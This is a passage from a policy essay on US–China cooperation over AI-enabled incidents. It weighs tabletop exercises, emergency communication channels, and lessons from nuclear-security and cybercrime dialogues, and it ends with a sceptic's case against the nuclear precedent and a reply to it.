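| The existence of a software flaw, and when a repair will be ready | How to exploit the flaw before the repair is ready |

The software flaw is the most awkward item because a warning would let Chinese banks protect themselves, but a detailed one would also let Chinese hackers use the flaw against banks that had not yet repaired it. No Chinese institution joined the group that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos for defence, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote an analyst who calls such access "politically radioactive". An exercise can use an invented flaw to test a warning procedure without risk to real banks.

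The false clue would test a point on which two American proposals disagree. Chan wants an emergency channel partly so that each government can ask whether the other was behind an attack. Elmgren and Koh want theirs to carry only technical facts, not questions of blame. The governments could do both if technical teams exchanged server records while diplomats separately asked about responsibility. The exercise would show whether the two conversations can stay separate under pressure.

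It would also show whether the other side answers. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. The military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, and an automated attack on a bank could be over by then. Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian agencies for the AI channel because military contacts are especially likely to stop during a dispute.

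Either government could cancel such exercises over new sanctions, a leak of one side's answers or a quarrel over Taiwan. A real Chinese intrusion into an American bank in the same month would also make the imaginary one hard to justify. Xiao advises against announcing new restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also favours meeting online or in a third country, partly because experts fear that taking part could make later travel difficult.

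Experts outside government could run the first exercise while officials watch, then hand it over to them if it goes well. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is an obvious host. It has held twelve rounds, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that such work lasted because it never depended on the support of national leaders. Officials would eventually have to take part, because outside experts cannot order a company to preserve its records.

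The governments that held the 2016 exercise called it "effective", but their praise does not show that it was. More usefully, they then met in December 2016 to review how quickly and how well each had answered the other's requests for help, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The speed and quality of replies would also be a suitable measure for AI incidents, because a slow or empty reply is easy to recognise.

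### The case that the precedent misleads

Supporters of cooperation on AI often cite nuclear history. A November 2025 China Daily article recommends the cooperation between American and former Soviet laboratories as a model. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Fred Teng, who heads an institute on US–China relations, also drew a comparison with the Cold War.

A sceptic could accept that exercises and training are possible and still think the comparison does more harm than good. Nuclear security was marginal to the US–China rivalry, since neither country's power depended on who guarded a small reactor in Nigeria, but AI is central to it. If official cooperation on nuclear security stopped after 2018, cooperation on AI, the harder subject, should be even more fragile. The nuclear projects also removed material that terrorists could not make themselves, and Zheng's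 analysis suggests that AI offers no equivalent. Officials who think they are repeating a success may therefore use up scarce goodwill on meetings that stop few attackers, while their experts teach a competitor something useful. No single source makes this whole argument, but it combines the most serious doubts that Zheng, O'Hanlon, Sullivan and RAND raise separately.

AI as a whole may be at the centre of the rivalry between the US and China, but neither country gains an advantage from letting a gang shut down a hospital. Zheng rejects a direct copy of the nuclear system but still favours cooperation, and Sullivan thinks the differences between AI and nuclear technology make talks more urgent. Besides a model, attackers need servers, ways to launder money or, for a biological weapon, laboratory supplies, and governments can police all of these. The two countries would also lose little from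 a failed attempt if the first steps were a list of telephone numbers and a one-day exercise.

This reply is convincing for incident warnings, fraud and training, where the two sides can help each other without discussing how to build a better model. It is much weaker for joint tests of the most advanced systems, and it offers no way to retrieve a dangerous model after release. Even the modest steps could distract governments that treat them as a substitute for securing their own companies.

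The cybercrime talks may be a closer precedent than the nuclear ones, because they already dealt with software, private companies and criminals who use foreign servers to hide. They also continued after a change of US president. In 2017 the Trump administration began a new dialogue with China on law enforcement and cybersecurity, and both sides agreed to keep using the cybercrime hotline, as VOV World's *China, US boost cooperation in counternarcotics, cyber security* reported. The cybercrime talks are a better guide to what an AI incident channel should do from day to day. The nuclear work has a longer history, so it gives more evidence of how joint projects fare when US–China relations worsen.
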